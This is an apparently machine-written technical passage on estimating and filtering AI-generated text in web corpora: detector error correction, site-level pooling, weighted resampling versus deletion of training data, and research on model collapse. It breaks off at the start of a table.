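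Two detectors can give similar totals for a corpus even when they disagree about which pages are machine-generated. Pew compared Open Pangram with a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 pages. The two gave similar overall shares and agreed on 96% of the pages, but most of the pages were human-written, so high agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61. That implies each detector classified as human roughly a third of the pages that the other flagged.

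Graphite measured its detectors' errors but did not use them to adjust its result. The average false-positive rate was 1.7% and the average miss rate was 1.1%. Applying the formula with these rates would lower the estimated share of machine-written articles only from 49.9% to 49.6%. However, Graphite measured the miss rate on articles that three recent models wrote from summaries, which may be easier to detect than machine-written articles on the web. If the detectors caught only 85% of those web articles, the corrected share would be about 58%.

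The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Pangram flagged 1.8% of Graphite's articles dated before ChatGPT, whereas Pangram 4 flagged almost none of Visokay and colleagues' control pages. Graphite took its articles from a crawl made in March 2026, so site owners could have rewritten some of them with a language model after the original date. Visokay and colleagues used copies that Common Crawl had saved before 2022. The two studies also used different versions of Pangram and different kinds of pages, which could also explain the gap. Even so, a curator who wants human text for testing should prefer copies saved before ChatGPT to recent copies of pages dated before it.

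Dolezal and colleagues chose Pangram after testing four detectors on 20 human and 20 machine texts in each length range. Even if a detector makes no mistakes on 20 texts, its true error rate could be as high as 14%. Their estimate of 35% could therefore be noticeably too high or too low.

These studies also define machine text differently. Pew and Dolezal et al. include pages that a model edited, while Graphite counts an article only if it contains more machine text than human text. Correcting for detector errors cannot determine which definition to use.

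### Estimating a share from word frequencies

It is possible to skip the labels for individual documents altogether. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human abstracts and 9% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 3% of the abstracts in a collection, then

b = (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.09 − 0.01) = 0.25,

so about a quarter of the collection is machine-written. This is the same correction as before, with the word as a very weak detector that has a sensitivity of 9% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

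One word gives an unreliable answer, so the full method uses many. Let P(xᵢ) be the probability of the words in document i if a person wrote it, and Q(xᵢ) the probability if a model did. Researchers estimate both from texts of known origin, and then choose the b that maximises

Σᵢ log[(1 − b)P(xᵢ) + bQ(xᵢ)].

Weixin Liang and colleagues, who also tested detectors on the TOEFL essays, applied this approach to scientific papers and peer reviews. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that language models produced 6% to 17% of the peer reviews for leading machine-learning conferences. Elazar and Antoniak used a similar method alongside Pangram.

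The method needs up-to-date word frequencies for both people and models. Bestvater and colleagues counted 27 words that chatbots use unusually often, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the rate of these words barely changed, from 25.7 to 26.0 per 10,000 words, while the rate of em dashes more than doubled, from 5.3 to 11.2. An estimate based on the words would show almost no growth in machine text, while one based on em dashes would show rapid growth. Newer models may have lost some of the older models' patterns and gained others. The method will also count some human writing as machine text if people copy a chatbot's vocabulary.

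### From a share back to pages

The correction changes the estimated share of machine-written pages but not the flags on individual pages, so a curator who learns that a third of English-only pages are machine-written still doesn't know which third. The curator can use the corrected share as the base rate when converting detector scores to probabilities, but ranking the pages by probability gives the same order as ranking them by score.

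The share of machine-written pages can help a curator decide where to filter. On .gov sites, where that share is about 6%, about 43% of open Pangram's flags would be wrong, assuming its benchmark sensitivity and its usual false-positive rate for those sites. Leaving .gov pages unfiltered might then be better than losing about three human pages for every four machine-written ones removed.

### Pooling pages by website

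A website falls between a single page and a whole corpus. If one source wrote most of a site, combining several scores that are unreliable on their own can give a reliable verdict on the site. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) uses this idea to find English-language websites that consist mostly of machine-written prose.

1. Extract the main text of each page, without menus and footers.
2. Drop pages with fewer than 200 tokens, pages that contain little continuous prose, and pages that share more than half their text with others on the site.
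3. Score 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars.
4. Summarise the scores by their 10th, 20th and so on up to 90th percentiles.
5. Give these nine numbers to a simple classifier, which labels the whole site.

For training and testing, they used 10,000 sites from 2014 as human examples. They made machine-written versions of 1,172 of those sites by having language models replace the main text of each page. Each error rate in the table is the 90th percentile across 30 random splits of the sites into training and test sets.

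| Pages per site | Machine-written sites missed | Human sites wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2% | 0.70% |
| 15 | 1.5% | 0.12% |

Pooling pages from a site reduces errors a great deal, but less than it would if the errors on each page were independent. Suppose a site's label came from a majority vote of 15 pages, each with the one-page error rates above. With independent errors, the vote would miss about 0.07% of machine-written sites and almost never flag a human one. The actual classifier is not a majority vote, but it makes more errors than this, which suggests that most of them come from sites where the detector makes the same mistake on many pages. One wrongly flagged site hosts the Bible, which Binoculars scores as highly predictable. Another is an HP shopping site whose extracted text still contained standard disclaimers.

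A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors on any two pages of a site have a correlation of r, then n pages carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.3, 15 pages are worth about three, and no number of pages is worth more than 1/r, or 3.3. Because open Pangram's false positives cluster by site, scoring more pages from an affected site would mostly repeat the error. Removing repeated text helps. In He and Govindan's test, dropping pages that mostly duplicated others cut the false-positive rate from 0.22% to 0.12%.

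The same clustering affects estimates for the whole web. Visokay and colleagues' model accounts for similarities between pages on the same domain only where the page groups capture them, because adding an effect for each of 505,974 domains would have taken too much computing, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

He and Govindan ran their system on 117,069 sites from Common Crawl. It labelled as mostly machine-written 2.0% of the sites that first appear in the archive in the second half of 2022, and 20.9% of those that first appear in the first seven months of 2026. They treat these figures as lower bounds because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. After Wix overhauled its AI website builder in September 2026, the system detected none of 67 new Wix sites, although it had detected nearly all the earlier ones. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus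 5.5, and pooling can't help when the detector misses every page.

The system recognised all 67 new Wix sites when it used Pangram's commercial detector instead of Binoculars. He and Govindan estimate that labelling 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 with Binoculars.

Pooling also leaves most sites without a label. Only 9% of the about 1.3 million sites the researchers sampled had 15 suitable pages. Small sites, where Visokay and colleagues find the most machine text, rarely have that many.

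A label for a whole site can be wrong for its older pages. He and Govindan looked at 883 established sites that their system had labelled as mostly machine-written. Binoculars flagged 65.3% of the pages published after ChatGPT's release, but only 5.4% of the earlier ones. A curator who deleted these sites would lose years of human writing, so it would be safer to pool old and new pages separately.

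## What happens when detector scores decide what a model trains on?

After scoring every document in a pool, a curator needs a rule for turning the scores into a training set. Hard filtering deletes every document that scores above a threshold. Weighted resampling gives each document a weight that falls as its score rises, then draws documents at random with replacement, with probability proportional to weight. Some documents therefore appear several times in the training set and others not at all.

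In theory, weighted resampling can fully cancel the effect of machine text on the training data, but it needs far better scores than detectors provide. The main experiment with the method, by Drayson and colleagues, used weights so steep that they nearly amount to hard filtering.

### Weights that reproduce human writing

As before, H(x) and M(x) are the probabilities that a person and a model write text x, and b is the base rate. A text drawn at random from the pool is x with probability

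(1 − b)H(x) + bM(x).

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person wrote x, given the whole text, is

π(x) = (1 − b)H(x) / [(1 − b)H(x) + bM(x)].

If the curator weights each text by π(x), the chance of drawing x is proportional to the product of these two expressions, (1 − b)H(x). The factor 1 − b is the same for every text, so it cancels when the chances are rescaled to add up to 1, leaving H(x), the distribution of human writing.

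The earlier example with three possible restaurant reviews shows how this works. Suppose half the pool is machine-written.

| Review | Written by people | Written by the model | Share of pool | Probability of being human | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 45% | 0.44 | 40% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 30% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 25% | 0.60 | 30% |

Resampling corrects the surplus of A and the shortage of C, so the three reviews appear exactly as often as they do in human writing. A model wrote about 49% of the selected texts, but this doesn't affect the new model's training, because a machine-written copy of review B contains the same words as a human one.

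The idea predates the worry about machine text on the web. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Training for Text Generation with Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) gives the same derivation for a pool of real and generated text, and estimates the weights with a classifier. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (2019) covers the case where all samples come from a generative model. The correct weight is then the ratio H(x)/M(x), and resampling is one way to apply it. According to *Mitigating Statistical Bias within Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2021), any calibrated classifier can estimate this ratio, as long as the curator corrects for the numbers of real and synthetic examples.

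The quality of the classifier's inputs also matters. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) used resampling to steer a generator of handwritten digits towards a target set. In one test, weights estimated from learned features produced 6.7% more of the desired images than weights estimated from raw pixels.

### Why calibrated scores are not enough

The derivation requires the probability that a text is human-written given everything in it, but a calibrated score gives only the proportion of human-written texts among all texts with that score.

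Let u be a calibrated probability that a text is human. Among texts with the same u, a share u are human, and each has weight u. The human share of the resampled training set is therefore

E[u²] / E[u],

where E is the average over the pool. Suppose that 500 texts have u = 0.9 and another 500 have u = 0.1, so half the pool is human. The first group supplies 90% of the draws, of which 90% are human. The second supplies 10%, of which 10% are human. The human share rises from 50% to 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%.

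A hard cut that keeps only the first group gives a higher human share, 90%, but it discards the 50 human texts, out of 500, that look most like machine writing.

The 18% of machine text left by resampling is harmless if the score captures everything relevant about origin, because the derivation then applies, but it can do harm otherwise. Suppose the 500 texts with u = 0.9 are 450 human news articles and 50 machine-written recipes. The score is calibrated, but resampling draws each recipe as often as each news article. In the extreme case, a detector gives every text the base rate, so all the weights are equal and resampling changes nothing.

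Unequal weights also reduce statistical power. *DCTRGAN* (2020), which reweights simulated samples, notes that the loss grows as the weights move away from 1. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of how much usable data remains. For the 1,000 texts above, it is about 610, compared with 500 for the hard cut.

The table uses the error rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated for open Pangram to show how the two rules would differ on the web. A page's score is whether the detector flagged it, and this is converted to a probability separately for each kind of page. For bilingual pages, the table again uses the detector's sensitivity on English pages.

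| | English-only pages | Bilingual pages |
|---|---|---|
| Machine share before selection | 33% | 20% |
| Probability that a flagged page is human | 11% | 61% |
| Probability that an unflagged page is human | 88% | 91% |
| Machine share after weighted resampling | 16% | 18% |
| Machine share after deleting flagged pages | 12% | 9% |
| Human pages lost by deletion | 4.5% | 28.5% |

On English-only pages, resampling would draw a flagged page about an eighth as often as an unflagged one. On bilingual pages, where most flags are wrong, it would draw flagged pages two-thirds as often as unflagged ones. The higher bilingual rate protects bilingual human writing but removes very little machine text. A curator who applied the English weights to bilingual pages would lose most of that protection.

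### The resampling experiment

Drayson and colleagues tested resampling on a chain of models, each trained partly on its predecessors' output. The figures below come from an early version of their paper, which used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and SmolLM2, a newer model from Hugging Face, with 360 million. The human text was WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles rated "good" or "featured" on the site.

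1. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on human passages of 512 tokens. This is generation 0.
2. Give the model the first 256 tokens of each passage and have it write the other 256.
3. Mix the resulting passages with human ones to form a pool.
4. Select a training set from the pool and fine-tune a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on it.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model, and continue up to generation 9.

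Because every generation starts from the same pre-trained model, errors can pass from one to the next only through the training data. The models learned to predict only the second half of each passage, so the human-written openings of the machine-generated passages did not count towards the loss.

The researchers used three mixtures, each described by three numbers (α, β, γ) that give the amounts of human text, the latest model output and older output relative to the size of the original human dataset. The mixture (1, 1, 0) is half human, and (0.5, 1, 0) is one-third human. The mixture (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is also one-third human once there is older output to include. The selection method had no access to these numbers.

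GPT-2 generated text with pure sampling in one set of runs and top-k sampling in another, while SmolLM2 used a temperature of 0.9 or top-k sampling. For each combination, the researchers compared resampling with a baseline trained on the whole pool and with an "Oracle", a perfect filter that removed every machine passage.

If qᵢ is the detector's score for passage i, its weight is

wᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)^c / Σⱼ (1 − qⱼ)^c,

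where c is an exponent that the paper calls b. From a pool of n passages, the program made 1.5n draws, taking no passage more than ten times.

The main measure was perplexity on held-out human Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity means the trained model predicts the text better. The table shows how much lower perplexity was at generation 9 with resampling than with the whole pool.

| Model and decoding setting | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
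|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top-k | 4.45% | 7.28% | 5.94% |
| GPT-2, pure sampling | 25.65% | 7.41% | 6.54% |
| SmolLM2, top-k | 2.52% | 3.56% | 3.50% |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 1.49% | 3.06% | 2.37% |

Resampling helped in all 12 cases, though usually by less than 8%. The 25.65% gain for GPT-2 with pure sampling is an outlier. In the other three rows, the half-human mixture had the smallest gain, presumably because it had the least damage to repair. The share of tokens that GPT-2 predicted correctly also rose by only 0.96% with that mixture, compared with 1.50% with the other two.

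If the resampled model had a perplexity of about 29, a gain of 25.65% would put the baseline at about 39. The baseline's perplexity was 31.82 in the mixture (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where only one-third of the text was human. A pool with more human text should not give a much higher perplexity. An unstable run or a mistake in the table could explain the figure, so the other results are a better guide to the size of the effect.

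The absolute values for the mixture (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) show how far resampling prevented collapse.

| Model and decoding setting | Generation 0 | Generation 9, whole pool | Generation 9, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top-k | 29.25 | 31.33 | 29.47 |
| GPT-2, pure sampling | 29.26 | 31.82 | 29.74 |
| SmolLM2, top-k | 13.36 | 14.00 | 13.51 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 13.36 | 13.95 | 13.62 |

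Resampling avoided between about 55% and 90% of the increase in perplexity. Machine text may not have caused some of the remaining increase, because generation 0 trained on twice as many different human passages as this mixture contains.

The effect on the models' own writing was less consistent. MAUVE measures how similar that writing is to human text by comparing the two distributions in a language model's embedding space. For GPT-2 with pure sampling, resampling raised MAUVE by 16% to 74%, depending on the mixture. For SmolLM2 at a temperature of 0.9, it raised MAUVE by 14% in one mixture and lowered it by 10% and 13% in the other two.

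With the half-human mixture, the resampled models had lower perplexity than those trained with the perfect filter. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is valuable. In the November 2025 version of the paper, they extend the experiment to four models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and again report an improvement over purely human data.

### An exponent that acts like a filter

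The exponent c is meant to correct the upward skew in the detector's scores. Drayson and colleagues calculate it from the classification threshold t:

c = 1 + t / (1 − t) = 1 / (1 − t).

For t = 0.8674, c is about 7.5. The next table compares the resulting weights with two alternatives. One uses 1 − q without an exponent. The other applies the base-rate correction for a pool that is half machine-written, assuming the scores were calibrated on the training mix. All weights are relative to the weight of a text scoring 0.05.

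| Detector score | No exponent | Base-rate correction | Exponent of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1/126 |
| 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 1/127,000 |
| 0.8674 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1/2,800,000 |

If a detector overstates the chance that texts are machine-written, a text scoring 0.50, exactly at the threshold, should get more weight than its score suggests. The base-rate correction raises its relative weight from 0.53 to 0.73, but the exponent cuts it to 0.008. The text then has almost no chance of selection, even though the detector would classify it as human if it scored slightly lower.

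The method therefore behaves almost like a hard filter with a gradual cutoff. A text that scores 0.09 gets half the weight of one that scores 0, and a text that scores 0.46 gets a hundredth. This is much stricter than deleting everything above 0.8674. Using the formula with a detector that has a higher threshold would make selection harsher, although raising the threshold of a hard filter makes it more lenient. A threshold of 0.95, for example, would give an exponent of 20.

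If the probabilities were accurate, an exponent c above 1 would distort the training data. The chance of drawing a text x would be proportional to H(x) × π(x)^(c−1), so the training set would favour human writing that models rarely produce. In the restaurant example, review C would make up 67% of the training set, although it makes up only 30% of the reviews people write.

The exponent can still be useful when scores are less informative. In the pool with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, it raises the human share from 82% to 90%, the same as the hard cut, because the second group is almost never selected. It may also undo the effect of label smoothing on obvious cases. For example, if half the pool is human and the detector gives every human passage 0.05 and every machine passage 0.95, machine passages would make up 5% of the draws without the exponent and almost none with it.

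The early version of the paper doesn't compare its results with those from an exponent of 1, or from deleting the texts that the same detector flags. The results support using a detector to select training data in this setting, but don't show that resampling works better than deletion.

### Did a larger training set produce the gain?

Another weakness of the comparison with the perfect filter is that the resampled models trained on three times as many examples. Every model went through its training set once. For every 1,000 human passages in the half-human pool, that meant 2,000 examples for the baseline, which trained on the whole pool, 1,000 for the models with the perfect filter, and 3,000 for the resampled models.

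If the steep weights excluded nearly all the machine passages, the resampled models trained on each human passage about three times on average, while the models with the perfect filter trained on each only once. Models often keep improving after the first pass of fine-tuning, so repetition alone could explain the gain.

The researchers' explanation holds only if useful machine passages reached the training set. With this exponent, that could happen often only if the detector gave those passages low scores. A fairer test, which the early version doesn't describe, would be to train on 3,000 draws from the 1,000 human passages.

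The larger sample is a less convincing explanation for the resampled models' advantage over training on the whole pool. They trained on 1.5 times as many examples as the baseline in every generation, which could give them a steady lead but doesn't explain why the baseline got worse over the generations while the resampled models stayed nearly stable.

The amount of data also affects other findings about model collapse. Drayson and colleagues found that including output from older generations made little difference, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that accumulating data greatly reduced collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on all the accumulated data, so their training sets kept growing. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared replacing old data, accumulating it, and training on fixed-size subsets of the accumulated data. It concludes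 that the way developers combine old and new data can limit collapse.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Drayson and colleagues only fine-tuned models that had already been trained on a large amount of other text. A developer who filters a web crawl is usually preparing data for pretraining, in which a model starts with random parameters. Mistakes in selecting data could matter more there because the model has no earlier training to offset them. The experiment also used only one kind of English text, and all its machine-generated passages came from a few known models and settings. Drayson and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that larger models collapse more severely. That would make preventing collapse more valuable for those models, but it doesn't show that their detector would be accurate enough to do so.

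Published comparisons of pretraining with and without an origin filter are hard to find, but several studies test part of the question. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, pretrained models on mixtures with different shares of synthetic text and found that performance fell as the share rose. This is a reason to try removing machine text, but the researchers knew which texts were synthetic, so their mixtures contained none of the errors a detector would make.

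Deletion also leaves less text to learn from. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) trained models on random samples of Common Crawl containing between 670 million and 10 billion tokens, and on versions of those samples that had been through one of five filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the full sample than with any filtered version, after enough passes through the data.

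The study tested quality filters on text from before 2023, so it can't show whether recent machine text is worth keeping. It suggests that deleting usable text does more harm when a developer has plenty of computing power but limited data. The samples were also far smaller than commercial pretraining datasets, and a commercial developer may have enough text left after filtering to avoid most repetition.

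The missing experiment could follow one that Anthropic ran on a different kind of filter. Anthropic used a classifier to remove potentially harmful information from pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on what remained. It reports that some filtering reduced the models' harmful knowledge without otherwise making them less capable. An equivalent study of filtering by origin would need models trained on the whole crawl, on a filtered crawl, and on a random sample the same size as the filtered crawl. The random sample would separate the effect of removing machine text from the effect of having less data.

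According to *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, existing studies of collapse differ in their tools, scopes and measures. The paper proposes collapsebench, a framework that automates repeated rounds of curation, training and generation. It could make it easier to compare deletion and resampling under the same conditions.

### Origin filtering in real training pipelines

Open developers publish many of their filtering rules. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a sequence of simple filters that reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion. They removed documents for the following reasons:

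- a web address containing a banned word
- too little or too much text
- too few letters and digits
- a lot of internal repetition
- a low score from a classifier for English
- sentences with many capitalised words or certain unwanted strings

None of these steps estimates whether a person or a model wrote the text. The repetition rule would catch some badly generated pages, but fluent machine writing could pass every test.

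*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) followed one kind of generated page through such filters. The study examined tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which leads crawlers into a maze of generated pages. Two Common Crawl snapshots contained 36 of the maze pages the study identified. One of the 36 had reached FineWeb, a public training dataset, among more than 443 million documents from those snapshots. This matches the study's reconstruction of the FineWeb filters, which let through 3% of maze pages.

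In the study, the filters removed most of the maze pages but did not separate defective tool output from clean content of the same kind. The study recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from. A record of a page's source could provide evidence that a detector can't get from the words alone.

*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes a filter that uses information about the source, but to respect consent. Its developers removed all pages from any website that blocks any AI crawler on a list, including copies going back to 2013. If the blocking sites have a higher share of human writing than average, this filter will increase the machine-written share of the remaining data, even though it serves its purpose well.

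Some curation methods add machine-generated text to the training data. *ReScraper* (2026) trains a model with 600 million parameters to extract the main text of a web page and then keep, edit, delete or rewrite it. The model rewrites pages that are informative but badly written. Models with 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored 3.8% to 4.7% higher on a set of standard tests when trained on this data than when trained on data from the best competing method.

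An origin filter that ran after ReScraper could delete the pages ReScraper had just improved. If the filter ran first, it would screen the original web pages, but the final dataset would still contain machine-written text. A developer who uses both therefore has to distinguish text that a model wrote for the dataset from machine-written text that was already on the web.

Many other developers disclose too little to show whether they filter by origin. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* (2024) noted that very little was known about how the training data for leading open models such as Llama 3 was made. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found that the documentation for Mistral 24B gave no explicit details of its pretraining data. The Qwen 2.5 report gave the size of its data, up to 18 trillion tokens, but did not name the exact sources.

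At least one company, Pangram, sells a service for removing synthetic text from training datasets. Its *AI detection for ML & data teams* page advertises an accuracy of 99.98%, and the sample code keeps a document if the detector estimates that less than 30% of it is AI-written. This rule would keep a 1,000-word page with 290 machine-written words but delete one with 310, including its 690 human-written words.

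## Which errors harm the trained model?

When a curator filters training data with a detector, errors can remove human writing or leave machine text in the data. The best threshold depends on how much each kind of error harms the new model. Researchers disagree about how harmful machine text is, largely because they make different assumptions in their experiments about what happens to the human text.

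### Weighing the two errors

Let p be a calibrated probability that a page is machine-written. Let c_FP be the cost of deleting a human page and c_FN the cost of keeping a machine-written one. Deleting the page has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Deletion is therefore the better choice when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The table applies this rule to the web, using probabilities derived from open Pangram's estimated error rates. A flagged page has an 89% chance of being machine-written if it is English-only and a 39% chance if it is bilingual. For unflagged pages, the chance is 12% if English-only and 9% if bilingual.

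| Cost of losing a human page : cost of keeping a machine page | Delete if p is above | Pages to delete |
|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 0.90 | None |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | Flagged English-only pages |
| 1 : 4 | 0.20 | All flagged pages |
| 1 : 9 | 0.10 | All flagged pages and all unflagged English-only pages |

The top row describes scarce human text, such as writing in a language with few websites. The bottom row describes human text so plentiful that losing a page hardly matters. In the bottom row, the rule rejects every English-only page, even those that passed the detector, so a curator in that situation should look for a cleaner source, such as crawls from before 2022.

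Discarding a page does more harm when few similar pages remain, so losing a page in a rare dialect can do considerable harm even when English text as a whole is plentiful. It may well be plentiful, as Schaeffer and colleagues cite an estimate of one quadrillion tokens available for pretraining, compared with 15 trillion in the training data of Llama 3. The effect of keeping a machine-written page also varies, and if the page improves the new model, the curator should keep it whatever its detector score.

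### Replacing human text or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues studied a severe case, in which each model's output replaces all earlier text. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small Meta model, on WikiText-2 and had it continue every 64-token passage using beam search. They trained the next model only on those continuations, and repeated the process for nine generations.

The model trained on human text had a perplexity of 34, and later generations scored 20 to 28 points higher, which is worse. They had still learned much of the task, since the perplexity before any fine-tuning was 115. In another run, the researchers kept a random 10% of the human text in every generation and found only minor degradation. That run also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the human text may not explain the whole difference.

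Total collapse, in which only one possible output remains, would take far longer than nine generations. Schaeffer and colleagues study a simple case, like the repeated die rolls described earlier, where each model copies the frequencies in its training sample. The expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. For a dataset the size of the web, they estimate trillions of generations. Rare items disappear much sooner. An item expected to appear once in a large sample has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample.

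Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when model-written text replaces earlier training data and when it is added to that data. They pretrained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size for training the next one. The loss on the original kind of story rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added them to all the earlier stories.

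Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so the researchers ran a control in which the data grew at the same rate but was entirely synthetic. The models still got worse, but more slowly, so both keeping the original data and having more data matter. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original data, TinyStories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed original source rather than of human writing in particular.

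A linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, shows why the two methods differ. Suppose each new batch of synthetic data adds the same amount of random error. If the batch replaces all earlier data, all of that error carries over to the next model. If it is one of i equal batches, it shifts the model's weights only 1/i as far, so it adds 1/i² as much to the average squared error. The table gives the total error relative to a model trained on the original data.

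| Generation | Replace | Replace, with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

When new text is added to the old training data instead of replacing it, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) emphasises that this workflow does not distinguish real from synthetic data. A curator who keeps the old text could therefore get this benefit without a detector.

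*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that others still collapse severely. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulation can't improve performance from one generation to the next.

Average error can also hide a loss of variety. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with images of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the rise in error. The later models still produced faces of different genders, but the faces no longer seemed to have glasses or accessories.

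*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) analyses a theoretical game in which a generator sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid strings. An adversary can mix in the generator's own earlier outputs, including invalid ones, and the generator cannot tell which examples these are. The replayed outputs do no harm if some fixed number of examples is enough for every language the adversary might choose, but they can make success impossible if the number needed depends on the language.

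As a defence, the generator could ignore any string it has already produced. It would then discard valid evidence if the adversary later showed one of those strings as a genuine example, much as a detector does with a false positive. The result describes a worst case and concerns only whether strings are valid, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem would be on the web.

### Does a small share of machine text matter?

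Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by asking a different question. They considered a single round of training on a mixture with a fixed synthetic share, and asked whether adding more of the same mixture keeps improving the model. For a linear model with many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

E ≈ σ²d/n + m²c²,

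where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, σ² the noise in the data and m the synthetic share. The mismatch c² measures how far the relationship in the synthetic data differs from the real one. More data shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged.

This is the basis for their warning that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% share keeps the error from falling below 0.0001. The ordinary error falls to that level only with 10,000 examples per input. At a share of 33%, the floor is 0.11, and the ordinary error reaches it with about nine examples per input. "Collapse" here means that extra data eventually stops helping, which can happen to a model that is already very good.

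The formula also gives a rough idea of what a filter might achieve. Among English-only pages, deleting those that open Pangram flags would cut the machine-written share from about 33% to 12%. If the remaining machine text had the same mismatch as the text removed, the floor would fall to about a seventh of its original height, because it depends on the square of the share.

These results don't contradict the accumulation experiments. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow without limit over many generations, and errors can have a constant floor and still be limited. In the accumulation model, the mismatch comes from random error in fitting earlier models, so larger datasets reduce it, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues keep it fixed however much data there is.

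Researchers who define collapse differently can disagree about the same graph. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen at all. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still lists both the finding that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and the finding that accumulating real data can mitigate it.

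The evidence for a floor in language models is weaker than the theorem. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and a smaller model's imitations of them. Moderate amounts of imitation slowed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but observed only the slowdown.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) and found that synthetic text can help. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters each, on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages or by writing new textbook chapters from keywords or outlines.

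With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary pages alone. Rewritten pages alone had no such advantage. Textbook chapters alone and a mixture that was two-thirds textbook both gave clearly worse results than web text. A mixture that was one-third textbook overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but its advantage seemed to shrink for larger models.

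Dohmatob and colleagues assume that a model is tested on the same kind of data as the real part of its training set, so synthetic data can only move it away from the target. Kang and colleagues trained on raw web pages from Common Crawl but tested on other collections, including Wikipedia articles. Cleaned-up pages may prepare a model better for such a test than the originals do. Similar vocabulary doesn't explain the gain, because Common Crawl's word frequencies were the closest to those of the test sets.

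Kang and colleagues studied only one round of training, using synthetic text they had made for the purpose. Their results are good evidence against treating every machine-written page as harmful, but they don't show that unlabelled machine text on the web is equally useful. Mistral's rewrites were also based on human pages, whereas a web page may contain text that a model wrote from a one-line prompt.

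### Do detectors miss the harmful text?

The error floor depends on how much the machine text differs from human writing as well as on its share of the training data, so the machine texts that a detector misses matter more than their number alone suggests. A detector could not identify text with exactly the same distribution as human writing, but training on that text would do no harm.

Many misses have another cause. For example, the out-of-date detector that missed nearly all of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts had not learned to recognise that model's writing. A curator therefore can't assume that a text that passes a detector is close to human writing.

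Drayson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about which machine text does harm. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had proposed that the method of generating text contributes to collapse. Drayson and colleagues tested this by running their chain of models with no human text after generation 0, apart from the opening of each passage, and changing only the decoding setting. The table shows perplexity on human Wikipedia text at generation 9 and the diversity score of the models' own writing. At generation 0, perplexity was about 29 for GPT-2 and 13.4 for SmolLM2. Human text has a diversity score of 89.

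| Decoding setting | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
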